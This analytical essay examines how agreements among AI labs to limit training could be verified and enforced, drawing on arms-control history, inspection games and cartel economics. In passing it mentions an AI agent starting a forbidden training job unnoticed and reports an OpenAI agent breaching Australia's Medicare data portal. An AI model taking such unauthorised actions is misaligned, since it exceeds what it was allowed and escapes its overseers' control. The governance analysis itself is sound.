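No binding agreement between labs exists yet, so no lab can have falsely accused another of breaking one. But a lab might be tempted to, because an inspection could delay a rival's next product, unsettle its investors and reveal how it trains its models. Labs already describe each other to investors when it suits them, as OpenAI did in its memo on Anthropic's computing capacity. A lab that wants to leave an agreement could also accuse a rival of breaking it to justify leaving first.

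Strategic accusations make genuine ones less believable. Suppose Lab A would accuse Lab B in 80% of cases with a real breach and, by honest mistake, in 10% of cases without one. An accusation then multiplies the odds of a breach by eight. If Lab A would also invent a charge in another 30% of the cases without a breach, the multiplier falls to two, and an accusation raises the probability of a breach from 5% to only about 10%.

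One remedy is to make an accusation worth less to the accuser. If Lab A accuses Lab B, the evaluator should tell Lab A only the verdict. If evaluators also inspect every lab at random, Lab B's investors won't be able to infer from a visit that somebody suspects it. Lab A could pay for the inspections it requests, and forfeit a deposit if the panel finds that it acted in bad faith. If a false charge would earn Lab A $40 million and the panel recognises half of such charges, the deposit has to exceed $80 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

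Lab A should lose its deposit only if it knew the accusation was false or had no real basis for making it. If it also lost the deposit for honest mistakes, it would keep quiet about the ambiguous signs that an evaluator ought to check. A whistleblower at Lab B, who has no competing product to sell, shouldn't have to pay a deposit.

### Breaches that the leadership did not know about

Lab B's chief executive may admit a breach but deny having known about it. The denial could be true. A team might mislabel a run to meet a deadline, or an AI agent might start a forbidden job before any person noticed.

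Shevardnadze used this defence for Krasnoyarsk. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* quotes him as saying that the Soviet leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station". Hoffman calls a similar claim by Shevardnadze dubious, because he had signed a document on the dispute in November 1987, almost two years before the admission. The defence minister and the General Staff had pushed for the site, so the decision did not come from low-level officials.

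Dated records are the best way to test a chief executive's claim of ignorance. The evaluator should find out when a manager was first warned, who could see the mislabelled job, and what happened next. If the chief executive stopped the run and reported it within two days, the claim is plausible. If the run continued for a month after an engineer's warning, it matters little whether the chief executive read the message.

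The other labs can act before they know whether the breach was intentional. Lab B gained a forbidden model whoever ordered the run, so it should have to stop the training and lock the model away as soon as the evaluator confirms the breach. The size of the penalty can then depend on intent. But ignorance shouldn't excuse a lab completely, or its managers would have a reason to avoid finding out what their staff and AI agents were doing.

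## How fast detection must be to make cheating unprofitable

Every step in settling a dispute takes time, and a lab that has cheated can keep training while the others argue. If its managers expect to finish training before anyone can stop them, the prospect of a fair and accurate verdict afterwards won't deter them.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a breach is worth G to Lab B if it succeeds, but costs Lab B a penalty P if the others catch it in time to take the gain away. Let q be the chance that they do. Keeping the agreement is worth 0, and cheating is worth, on average,

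(1 − q) × G − q × P

Cheating loses money when this is negative, which happens when

q > G / (G + P)

| Size of the penalty | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| Four times the gain | 20% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| A ninth of the gain | 90% |
| A ninety-ninth of the gain | 99% |

The lower rows apply when the prize is a decisive lead. Lab B's managers may place any value on such a lead, but the company can't lose more than it has. If they value the lead at ten times the whole company, even the threat of losing the company deters them only if q is above 10/11, or about 91%.

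Ordinary fines deter cheating far less. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November share offering. If a breach would add just 1% to the value of a company that size, the gain from cheating, G, is $14 billion. The $1 billion deposit suggested earlier for rewarding whistleblowers would then require a 93% chance of timely detection to make cheating unprofitable. Lowering that threshold to 50% would take a $14 billion deposit.

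The formula assumes that a lab's managers weigh the odds carefully, and they may not. A lab that expects to lose the race has little left to forfeit, so P is small for the lab most tempted to cheat. The decision also depends on the managers' own estimate of q. If the true chance is 60% but they believe it is 20%, they may cheat and get caught, which is bad for everybody.

The gain from cheating, G, can also be low. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued in 1988 that a lack of motive does more than inspections to prevent cheating on arms treaties. The same would be true of a lab whose leaders fear what they might build.

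### How long a breach stays hidden

If the other labs have a 10% chance of detecting a breach in any given month, a six-month project has a 0.9^6, or 53%, chance of staying hidden. At 30% a month, that chance falls to 0.7^6, or 12%. The probability of detection, q, is therefore 47% at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one. If the penalty equals the gain, q must exceed 50% to make cheating unprofitable, so a 10% monthly chance of detection is slightly too low.

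That assumes the others can stop Lab B the moment they notice something. If they need two months to check the evidence and act, a sign that appears in the fifth month is too late to help.

| Time needed after the first sign | q at 10% a month | q at 30% a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 88% |
| 2 months | 34% | 76% |
| 4 months | 19% | 51% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |

A system that has a 30% chance of detecting a breach each month, but takes four months to respond, deters cheating about as well as one that has a 10% monthly chance and responds immediately. Labs could therefore spend heavily on better sensors and lose nearly all the benefit by taking months to agree on a response.

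The calculation also assumes that each month brings a fresh chance of detection. But a breach that has survived five months of checks may be of a kind those checks can't detect. If there is a 30% chance that Lab B has found such a blind spot, q can't rise above 70% however long the project lasts. Repeating the same checks won't raise that limit, so it is better to add a different one.

### Observing, confirming, deciding and responding

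The detection lag is the time it takes to observe a sign of the breach and confirm what it means. The other labs then have to choose a response and carry it out. The numbers of days below are invented and assume a forbidden training run that takes 90 days.

| Step | With an embedded evaluator and rules agreed beforehand | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | 14 days, from a fortnightly sample of job records | 120 days, from spending figures and rumours |
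| Confirming | 3 days | 60 days |
| Deciding | 5 days | 30 days |
| Responding | 2 days | 30 days |
| Total | 24 days | 240 days |

In the left-hand column, the others stop Lab B about a quarter of the way through the run. In the right-hand column, Lab B has been using the finished model for five months.

Disclosures in 2026 have been closer to the slow case. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That delay of about three months is long enough to complete the run in the example.

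Confirmation can be slow even when a lab cooperates. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models in question. Its evaluators had begun work at Anthropic on 12 August. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were answering a much broader question than whether a particular job had run, but checking compliance with an agreement that limits the pace of research would require answering that broader question every time.

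### Adequate verification

Arms control negotiators had to decide how quickly they needed to detect cheating. In the 1970s American officials stopped promising that they could detect every violation. Instead they described verification as "adequate" and rated their confidence in it from very low to high (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, told the Senate in 1979 that verification was adequate if the United States could identify dangerously large violations in time to respond.

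The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification because it wanted a stricter-sounding term. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes the change and attacks the assumptions behind the older term, including the idea that small secret advantages don't matter. Yet the new test was very similar to Brown's. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set it out when defending the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

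In a December 1987 speech, preserved in the declassified CIA file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze said the aim was to detect militarily significant violations "in time to respond as necessary". He added that this ability would deter cheating. In January 1988 he told the Senate that the response had to deny the other side the benefit of the violation. By this standard, verification of an AI safety agreement would be adequate if it detected significant violations in time for a response that denied the violator the benefit.

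Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile. Only inspections anywhere, at any time and with no right of refusal would offer any hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on its own territory. AI labs that guard their training methods would also have to choose between allowing such inspections and accepting that a rival might hide a breach.

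Senator Jesse Helms objected that the Soviets had declared 650 of the missiles, while classified estimates allowed for up to 300 more, according to Belcher (1988), in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*. Nitze replied that the declared number was broadly within the range of American estimates, and that the Soviets could keep a significant secret force only "at great cost and risk". They could not flight-test hidden missiles, train crews or maintain bases without being detected, so they would trust the missiles less each year.

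Nitze's reply is much weaker for AI. A lab can test a hidden model indoors on the chips it already has, and the model becomes more valuable with use. The lab can benefit without doing anything as visible as a missile launch.

A standard that ignores small breaches also lets a lab commit many of them. At a 2014 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2015), the defence analyst Jim Thomas warned that Russia might be "salami slicing" the treaty with ambiguous infractions. Lab B could do the same by repeatedly using an allowance for miscounted runs, so an evaluator should add up the small breaches over a year and judge the total.

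### The clock for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assigns numbers to "significant" and "in time". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for one bomb. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency bases its detection goals, and so the frequency of its inspections, largely on conversion times.

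| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days if already metal, 1 to 3 weeks if a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency go most often to the places where a state has the least work left to do to make a bomb. But the agency's time goal for detecting a diversion of separated plutonium is at least three times as long as a state needs to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. A state that diverted metal just after an inspection could have the parts ready weeks before the next one. The agency's goals also leave no time for governments to respond.

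For AI, the significant quantity would be the smallest hidden effort that gives one lab a lead worth having. The conversion time would run from the start of that effort until the other labs could no longer cancel the lead. Nobody has measured either, and the times here are rough guesses.

| What Lab B already has | What it still has to do | Time until it benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in a warehouse | Install them and train a model | Six months or more |
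| Chips serving customers | Train a model | Weeks to months, depending on how many chips it diverts |
| A pretrained model | Carry out reinforcement learning | Weeks |
| A finished model that it has promised not to use | Give its researchers access | Hours |

Following the IAEA's logic, an evaluator could count warehoused chips twice a year and sample job records every two weeks. But a finished model would need a lock that raises an alarm immediately. A monthly visit would be nearly useless, because Lab B could use the model for 29 days and lock it up again before the next visit.

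The numbers are harder to set for AI because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, whereas the IAEA has no reason to revise its 8 kg figure for plutonium every year. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes that this decline may be rapid. If the required compute halves each year, a cap of 2 × 10^26 FLOP must fall to 2.5 × 10^25 after three years to rule out the same capability.

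A lab can also finish a run sooner by using more chips. The example run on 64,000 H100s for 90 days takes about 5.8 million chip-days. If the work can be spread efficiently over 250,000 chips, it takes 23 days. The size of the lab's whole fleet therefore determines how often an evaluator has to check, even if the agreement limits only single runs.

### Faster research shortens the time allowed

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

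Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers a computer can check, and points to a study in which AI agents did badly at open-ended research, often continuing with an approach that had clearly failed. So the figure may overstate how fast the models are improving at the research that would matter most in a breach.

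Suppose all labs have agreed to pause, a cheater's lead can't be undone once it equals six months of progress at the old pace, and the other labs have a 30% chance of noticing the cheating each month. A cheater working at the old pace would need six months to gain that lead, and the others would have about an 88% chance of noticing in that time.

| Speed of progress | Months until the lead is secure | q with an immediate response | q with a two-month response |
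|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6.0 | 88% | 76% |
| 1.4 times | 4.3 | 78% | 56% |
| 1.9 times | 3.2 | 68% | 34% |
| 2.8 times | 2.1 | 53% | 5% |

The evaluators in the third row are as good as those in the first. But with a two-month response and a penalty equal to the gain, cheating has become profitable, because the full two months is now subtracted from a much shorter period.

Detection may need to be even faster if the acceleration compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work for the overall pace of progress to double. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that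 factor, or four to nine times. Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally. If it is right, each researcher does ten days' work in a day, so Lab B's researchers would do 300 days' work with the forbidden model during a 30-day investigation. Their progress would still be much less than ten times the usual, because their experiments would have to wait for chips.

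Outsiders could also miss the acceleration. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, so it would not show up in chip purchases. Inspectors could not have relied on expert forecasts either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An inspection timetable based on that forecast would already be too slow. Labs could let the evaluator shorten the intervals between inspections whenever measured progress speeds up, without negotiating a new agreement.

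The tools for checking data centres are developing more slowly. Harack and colleagues think that nobody can reliably verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. If AI advanced at twice its old pace, those five years would bring as much progress as ten years did before. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still called for more research and testing in late November.

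### Why neither constant checking nor none is stable

Checking every lab all the time would maximize q, but checks cost money and are intrusive. The inspection game, which the mathematician Melvin Dresher applied to arms control in 1962, models how often an inspector should check. In the version below, a check costs the other labs $2 million and always catches a breach in time, while an undetected breach costs them $200 million.

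| | Lab B complies | Lab B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator checks** | Others lose $2 million; Lab B gets 0 | Others lose $2 million; Lab B loses P |
| **Evaluator doesn't check** | Others lose nothing; Lab B gets 0 | Others lose $200 million; Lab B gains G |

If the evaluator always checks, Lab B always complies, and the others will want to stop paying for checks that never find anything. If they stop checking, Lab B cheats, and they will want to start again. Neither always checking nor never checking is an equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

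In equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The evaluator checks with probability G / (G + P), which is the deterrence threshold, so Lab B is indifferent between cheating and complying. Lab B cheats just often enough that the others are indifferent about paying $2 million for a check. The expected benefit of a check is Lab B's chance of cheating times $200 million. This equals the cost when Lab B cheats 1% of the time.

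A bigger penalty does not reduce Lab B's 1% cheating rate. If the penalty P rises from G to 4G, the evaluator checks 20% of the time instead of 50%, and Lab B cheats as often as before. But lowering the cost of a check to $1 million halves the rate.

The others can do better by publicly committing to a rate of checks that they won't cut to save money. If that rate is, say, 55% when P equals G, Lab B loses by cheating and has no reason to try. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can gain from announcing its strategy in this way. An agreement should therefore set a minimum rate of checks and fund them in advance, because an evaluator that finds nothing for a year will come under pressure to check less often.

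Lab B should know how often to expect visits, but not when they will happen. If the evaluator makes exactly one visit in each six-month period, Lab B is safe from inspection for the rest of the period once the inspectors leave. If the evaluator instead decides at random each month, with a one-in-three chance of a visit, Lab B will get two visits every six months on average, and a visit in March won't change the chance of one in April.

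Automation could make constant checking affordable. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors, with AI agents reading company data, would make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. If so, each check might cost almost nothing. No lab has yet tested this with staff trying to deceive the agents.

### When a detected breach goes unpunished

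In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in his essay *After Detection—What?* that a country must be able and willing to respond to violations as well as detect them. Later experience mostly supports him. A working paper from the arms control project Deep Cuts calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect" of verification regimes. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) examines four cases, including Germany, which rearmed after the First World War, and North Korea, which acquired nuclear weapons.

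The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty only after Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and the United States became aware of a Russian problem only after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). American officials raised it with Russia from 2013. The State Department publicly declared a violation in 2014 and again in each of the next three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). By late 2018, Russia had already deployed several battalions with the missile, according to a later edition of that report. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

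The 2014 hearing, which borrowed Iklé's title, helps explain the delay. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, thought Russia wanted to be rid of the treaty and would welcome an American withdrawal. Steven Pifer, a former ambassador, pointed out that the Pentagon had no plans for such missiles and that allies were unlikely to host them. He recommended staying in the treaty for now and getting Russia's neighbours to apply pressure. Both positions were reasonable, but they left Russia facing little immediate penalty.

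Labs might also fail to respond to breaches they detect. Lab A's obvious response is to resume training, which may be what it fears. A government may not want to cripple its own country's leading lab, and several labs may each wait for another to act. If the others respond to only a fraction r of the breaches they detect, cheating is unprofitable only when q × r exceeds G / (G + P), where q is the probability of detection, G is the gain from cheating and P is the penalty. When r is one half, no amount of detection is enough if the penalty equals the gain. If the penalty is four times the gain, q must exceed 40% instead of 20%.

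A safety agreement could set the punishment before anyone cheats. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* complained that the Soviets had kept the gains from earlier violations without offsetting losses, and that the treaty provided no penalties. To avoid this problem, a bank could hold each lab's deposit and pay it out if the evaluator finds a breach, so the wronged lab would not have to decide whether to retaliate. This is probably the best use of deposits, even though they are too small to deter a lab that expects a decisive lead.

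Thomas wanted the United States to develop missile options in advance so that it could deploy them sooner after deciding to. He thought being visibly ready to leave the treaty might help preserve it. The equivalent for Lab A would be keeping a training run ready to start. However, a lab that is ready to train is also better prepared to cheat, so the evaluator would have to watch those preparations closely.

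The other labs can also respond by removing the benefit of cheating instead of punishing Lab B, as Nitze's standard requires. If they act early, they can do this by stopping the training run and locking up the model. If Lab B has already used the model for research, locking it up won't erase what the staff learned. The agreement could then require Lab B to suspend its capabilities R&D until the evaluator judges that its lead is gone. The suspension may have to last much longer than the breach did, if a month of research with the forbidden model was worth several months without it.

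## How the number of labs changes deterrence

In an agreement between two labs, each lab has one rival to watch. But Epoch AI's capacity estimates cover five American labs, and a deal that included China would add more. Each new member could cheat, but it can also help catch others that do.

### How many labs an agreement can support

Suppose n equal labs share a prize worth 1 unit a month for as long as they all keep an agreement. The prize might be the profits from selling AI services without the cost of a race. Each lab gets 1/n a month. A lab that cheats takes the whole prize for k months, until the others find out and respond. The agreement then collapses, and nobody gets anything more.

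Let d be the weight a lab puts on next month, so that a payoff of 1 next month is worth d today. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

(1/n) × (1 + d + d^2 + …) = 1 / (n × (1 − d))

and cheating is worth

1 + d + … + d^(k−1) = (1 − d^k) / (1 − d)

Cooperation holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

d^k ≥ 1 − 1/n

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives this condition for n companies that react after one period, and for two companies that react after several. Cheating gets more tempting as the number of labs rises, because each lab has a smaller share to lose and a larger share to take from its rivals.

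The table uses d = 0.95, which means that a lab values $100 next month at $95 today. This discount is much steeper than interest rates alone would justify, but a lab may also doubt that the agreement will last another month. The last column assumes that a collapse leaves each lab with half of its former share instead of nothing.

| Detection lag | Most labs the agreement can support | If a collapse costs each lab only half its share |
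|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 | 10 |
| 3 months | 7 | 4 |
| 6 months | 3 | 2 |
| 12 months | 2 | None |

In the previous section's example, an embedded evaluator and rules agreed beforehand cut the total lag from 240 days to 24. In this model, that reduction raises the number of labs an agreement could support from two to more than 20.

In the model, the labs are equal and equally patient, detection is certain after exactly k months, and there are no false alarms. A cheater can also take the entire prize at once, which is too pessimistic for most markets. If the cheater could take only half, an agreement with a three-month detection lag would hold among 14 labs instead of 7.

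### A race with one winner

The model also assumes that there is always another month. A cheater is punished by losing its future share, so the threat works only if the cheater will still need the others' cooperation. If three months of secret training give Lab B a lead that nobody can close, it loses nothing when the others find out in the fourth month. In that case, no value of d can sustain the agreement. The others have to stop Lab B before its lead is secure, as in the deterrence threshold for two parties.

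The chance that one company will win by permitted means weakens an agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two companies, either of which might make an invention that drives the other out of the market. If this happens with probability ρ in each period, the agreement holds only if the companies give the next period a weight of at least 1 / (2 × (1 − ρ)) relative to the current one, compared with 1/2 when there is no such risk. The minimum weight is 0.71 at ρ = 30%, and above 50% even perfectly patient companies would cheat.

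For n labs, the same reasoning gives (1 − 1/n) / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance in each period that one of them wins outright. Cooperation becomes impossible once ρ is greater than 1/n, so with seven labs, a 15% chance is too high. The labs would cheat because they would expect the partnership to end soon anyway.

### False alarms add up

Suppose monitoring wrongly flags each honest lab in 2% of quarters, and that these false alarms are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is then about 4% with two labs (1 − 0.98^2) and about 11% with six (1 − 0.98^6). Over two years, it is 28% with two labs and 62% with six.

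If every alarm suspended the whole agreement, as in Green and Porter's cartel, six honest labs would face nearly three times as many suspensions as two would. Penalties that apply only to the accused lab avoid this. The labs could also require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more real breaches. To keep the group's false-alarm rate at 4% with six members, they would have to cut each lab's rate to about 0.7%.

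The problem is much worse if every lab watches every other lab separately. With six labs, there are 30 pairs of watcher and watched. If each pair independently produces a false alarm in 2% of quarters, there will be at least one false alarm in 45% of quarters.

### Stigler on secret price cuts

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets with few sellers. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) describes companies that would like to fix prices together, though any of them can earn more by secretly undercutting the rest. Whether their agreement lasts depends on how well they can detect a secret price cut. The best evidence of one is that a rival is getting business it would not otherwise have had. Companies can't rely on the cheater to confess or on customers to tell the truth, since customers sometimes invent better offers to get a discount.

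That evidence is noisy. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (Carlton and Peltzman, 2010) describes a market in which 60 buyers each roll a die every week to choose among six sellers. Each seller expects ten sales a week but will often get fewer than eight through bad luck. It has to wait many weeks before it can tell bad luck from cheating, and if it accuses somebody too early, it may start a needless price war.

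The next table extends their example. One seller secretly cuts its price and lures away a tenth of each rival's customers. A rival becomes suspicious once its total shortfall is twice the normal random variation (two standard deviations).

| Sellers | Normal weekly sales of each | Cheater's extra sales | Weeks until a rival becomes suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 10% | About 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 30% | About 20 |
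| 6 | 10 | 50% | About 33 |

With more sellers, the cheater gains more and each victim takes longer to notice. Stigler's more detailed calculations similarly show that a cheater can safely take about the same amount from each rival however many there are, so its total gain grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals. With ten sellers, 100 customers and a 90% chance that a customer stays with its usual seller, a cheater could raise its sales by about 50% without being obvious to any single rival. If the nine others pooled their records, it could gain only about 29%. But Stigler warns that pooling gets expensive as the group grows, and that the cheater may be one of the companies supplying the records.

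Cheating is harder for AI labs to notice than for Stigler's sellers. A secret price cut takes customers from honest sellers immediately, whereas a secret training run takes nothing from Lab A until Lab B uses the model. Until then, Lab A has no lost sales to investigate, so it needs monitoring to get even the noisy evidence that sellers get from their own sales. Stigler also expected collusion to be harder where companies have no clear joint policy to agree on, and he gave the direction of research as an example.

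### More teams in a race without an agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI with no safety agreement between them. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team has a level of enmity, e, towards the others. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

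Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e / μ. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε whenever the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

s = μ / (e × n)

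or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge raises the danger here because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. Extra teams can make the race safer, however, if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five is unlikely to be weak. If capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can also be safer when teams know everyone's capability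 than when they know only their own.

This result doesn't imply that labs should avoid monitoring each other, because the information in the model is about who is ahead, and the model includes no agreement whose compliance could be checked. An evaluator can tell Lab A that Lab B stayed under its limit without revealing how good Lab B's AI is. EA Forum's *AI race* also warns that if teams believe ignorance is safer, they may become more secretive and find it harder to trust each other. Armstrong and colleagues accept this point, and think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage mergers.

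Adding labs also reduces each lab's share of any limit on total risk. The AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month per company assumes three frontier companies. With six, each would have to stay below about 0.5% a month to keep the total the same.

### Experiments with two to five firms

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reports an experiment that compared markets with two, three, four and five firms in the same set-up. Participants repeatedly decided how much their firm would produce, and the price fell as total output rose. They would all earn more if they all produced less, but each could gain by producing a little extra.

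Markets with two firms showed some collusion. Markets with three firms tended to produce the Nash level, which is the amount predicted when each firm looks after its own interests. Groups of four or five firms never colluded, and their output typically settled at or above that level.

In a later experiment by Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, players had 1,200 periods in which to learn to cooperate. Pairs of firms became collusive, but none of the four-firm markets did so permanently, and average output in those markets stayed above the Nash level.

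*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several similar studies. One found more collusion as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Another found more with two firms than with three, but the difference was not significant when the participants were managers.

Several of these results come from experiments in which the players could not communicate or could not punish one another. The results therefore show how quickly unspoken cooperation fails as a group grows. Four labs should have a better chance of cooperating than four of these players, because labs can sign a contract and hire an evaluator.

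### Cartels of different sizes

Real cartels do communicate, and their records show a much less clear effect of the number of members. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys dozens of studies and finds that the average cartel lasts about five years, though many fall apart within a year and some last for decades.

In a set of American price-fixing cases that Richard Posner published in 1970, large cartels lasted slightly longer than small ones. Of the 79 cartels with ten or fewer members, 52% lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the 28 larger ones. This evidence is weak, because if four more of the large cartels had ended within six years, the large cartels would have been no more likely than the small ones to last that long. Posner also measured the time until the authorities filed a complaint, so some of these cartels might have lasted longer without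 prosecution.

Other studies have had different results. In one American sample, most cartels that lasted ten years or more were in highly concentrated markets, where a few companies make most of the sales. A British study compared 71 industries that had legal, registered cartels with 80 competitive ones. Collusion became more common as concentration rose, but less common again at the highest levels. This may be because two or three dominant companies can keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

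Stigler's price data also show only a small effect from the number of competitors. Among 345 American radio stations, advertising rates were about 0.7% lower where a county had 10% more stations, and that difference could be due to chance.

Selection bias may explain part of the conflict between the cartel records and the experiments. Researchers mostly study cartels that prosecutors caught, and Levenstein and Suslow note that nobody knows how these differ from the ones that escaped. Large cartels have more members who might confess under a leniency programme, so they may be easier to catch. Very small groups may cooperate without holding meetings that would be evidence of a crime. A cartel that collapses after a month may leave no record.

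Suppose companies attempt 100 small cartels and 100 large ones. Twenty of the small ones and 80 of the large ones collapse within months, before anyone notices. The surviving small cartels last six years on average, and the surviving large ones last eight. A researcher who sees only the survivors will wrongly conclude that large cartels last longer. Stigler points out that there is also a bias in the opposite direction, because cartels that prevent cheating are less likely to attract attention, which makes cartels in general look less stable than they are.

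A cartel may also have more members because it succeeded, since high cartel prices let inefficient companies survive. Given these problems, the cartel studies can't give a maximum number of labs for a safety agreement, but they do show that groups of more than ten can cooperate for years.

### When more labs make cheating harder

The n-lab condition above keeps the detection lag fixed, but extra labs may shorten it. Suppose each honest lab has an independent 10% chance of noticing a breach in any month. If one of two labs is cheating, only one honest lab can notice, so the monthly chance of detection is 10%. If one of six is cheating, five can notice, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

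If h is the monthly chance that somebody notices, and a cheater again takes the whole prize until then, cooperation holds when

1 − d × (1 − h) ≥ n × (1 − d)

At d = 0.95, an agreement can support only two labs if the chance of detection stays at 10% however many labs join. If each additional lab adds an independent 10% chance, the agreement can support 16. But this result depends heavily on independence. If the first rival has a 10% chance and each further one adds only 2%, because they all look at the same satellite images and read the same news, the limit is three. New members help most if they have access to different evidence, such as a cloud company's contracts with the lab or a chip maker's records of its orders.

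Staff who change jobs are another source of evidence. An engineer who leaves Lab B can move to five other labs in a group of six, but only one in a group of two, so over time more former Lab B employees will work for its rivals. If one of them reports a suspected breach to the evaluator, Lab B has less power to retaliate than it would against its current staff.

A cheater that starts far behind may also gain less than the model assumes. Suppose a small lab has 5% of the market and could reach 15% by cheating. At d = 0.95, the other labs would have seven months to detect the cheating and respond before it became worthwhile. They would have only three months in a group of six equal labs where a cheater could take the whole market.

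However, a small lab that could jump straight to first place would be the most tempted to breach an agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a company with a small share has the most to gain from taking the whole market and the least to lose if cooperation ends. Evaluators should not assume that a lab is harmless because it is behind, especially if it has plenty of chips and is behind only because its methods are worse.

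### Who pays for checks and punishment

Every lab benefits when somebody catches a cheat, so each would prefer that another lab did the checking. In the previous section's inspection game, a check cost $2 million and an undetected breach cost the other labs $200 million, so a check was worth its price if the chance of cheating was above 1%. With six labs, five victims split that loss, so each loses $40 million. A single victim would pay for the check only if it thought the chance of cheating was above 5%. If the five shared the cost, each would pay $400,000 and the threshold would be 1% again. The agreement should therefore collect the money in advance.

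The same problem arises with punishment. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that a threat deters cheating only if the others will want to carry it out after someone cheats. For instance, Google rents chips to Anthropic. If Anthropic broke an agreement, Google could stop renting to it, but Google would lose the rent, while OpenAI would benefit without giving up any revenue.

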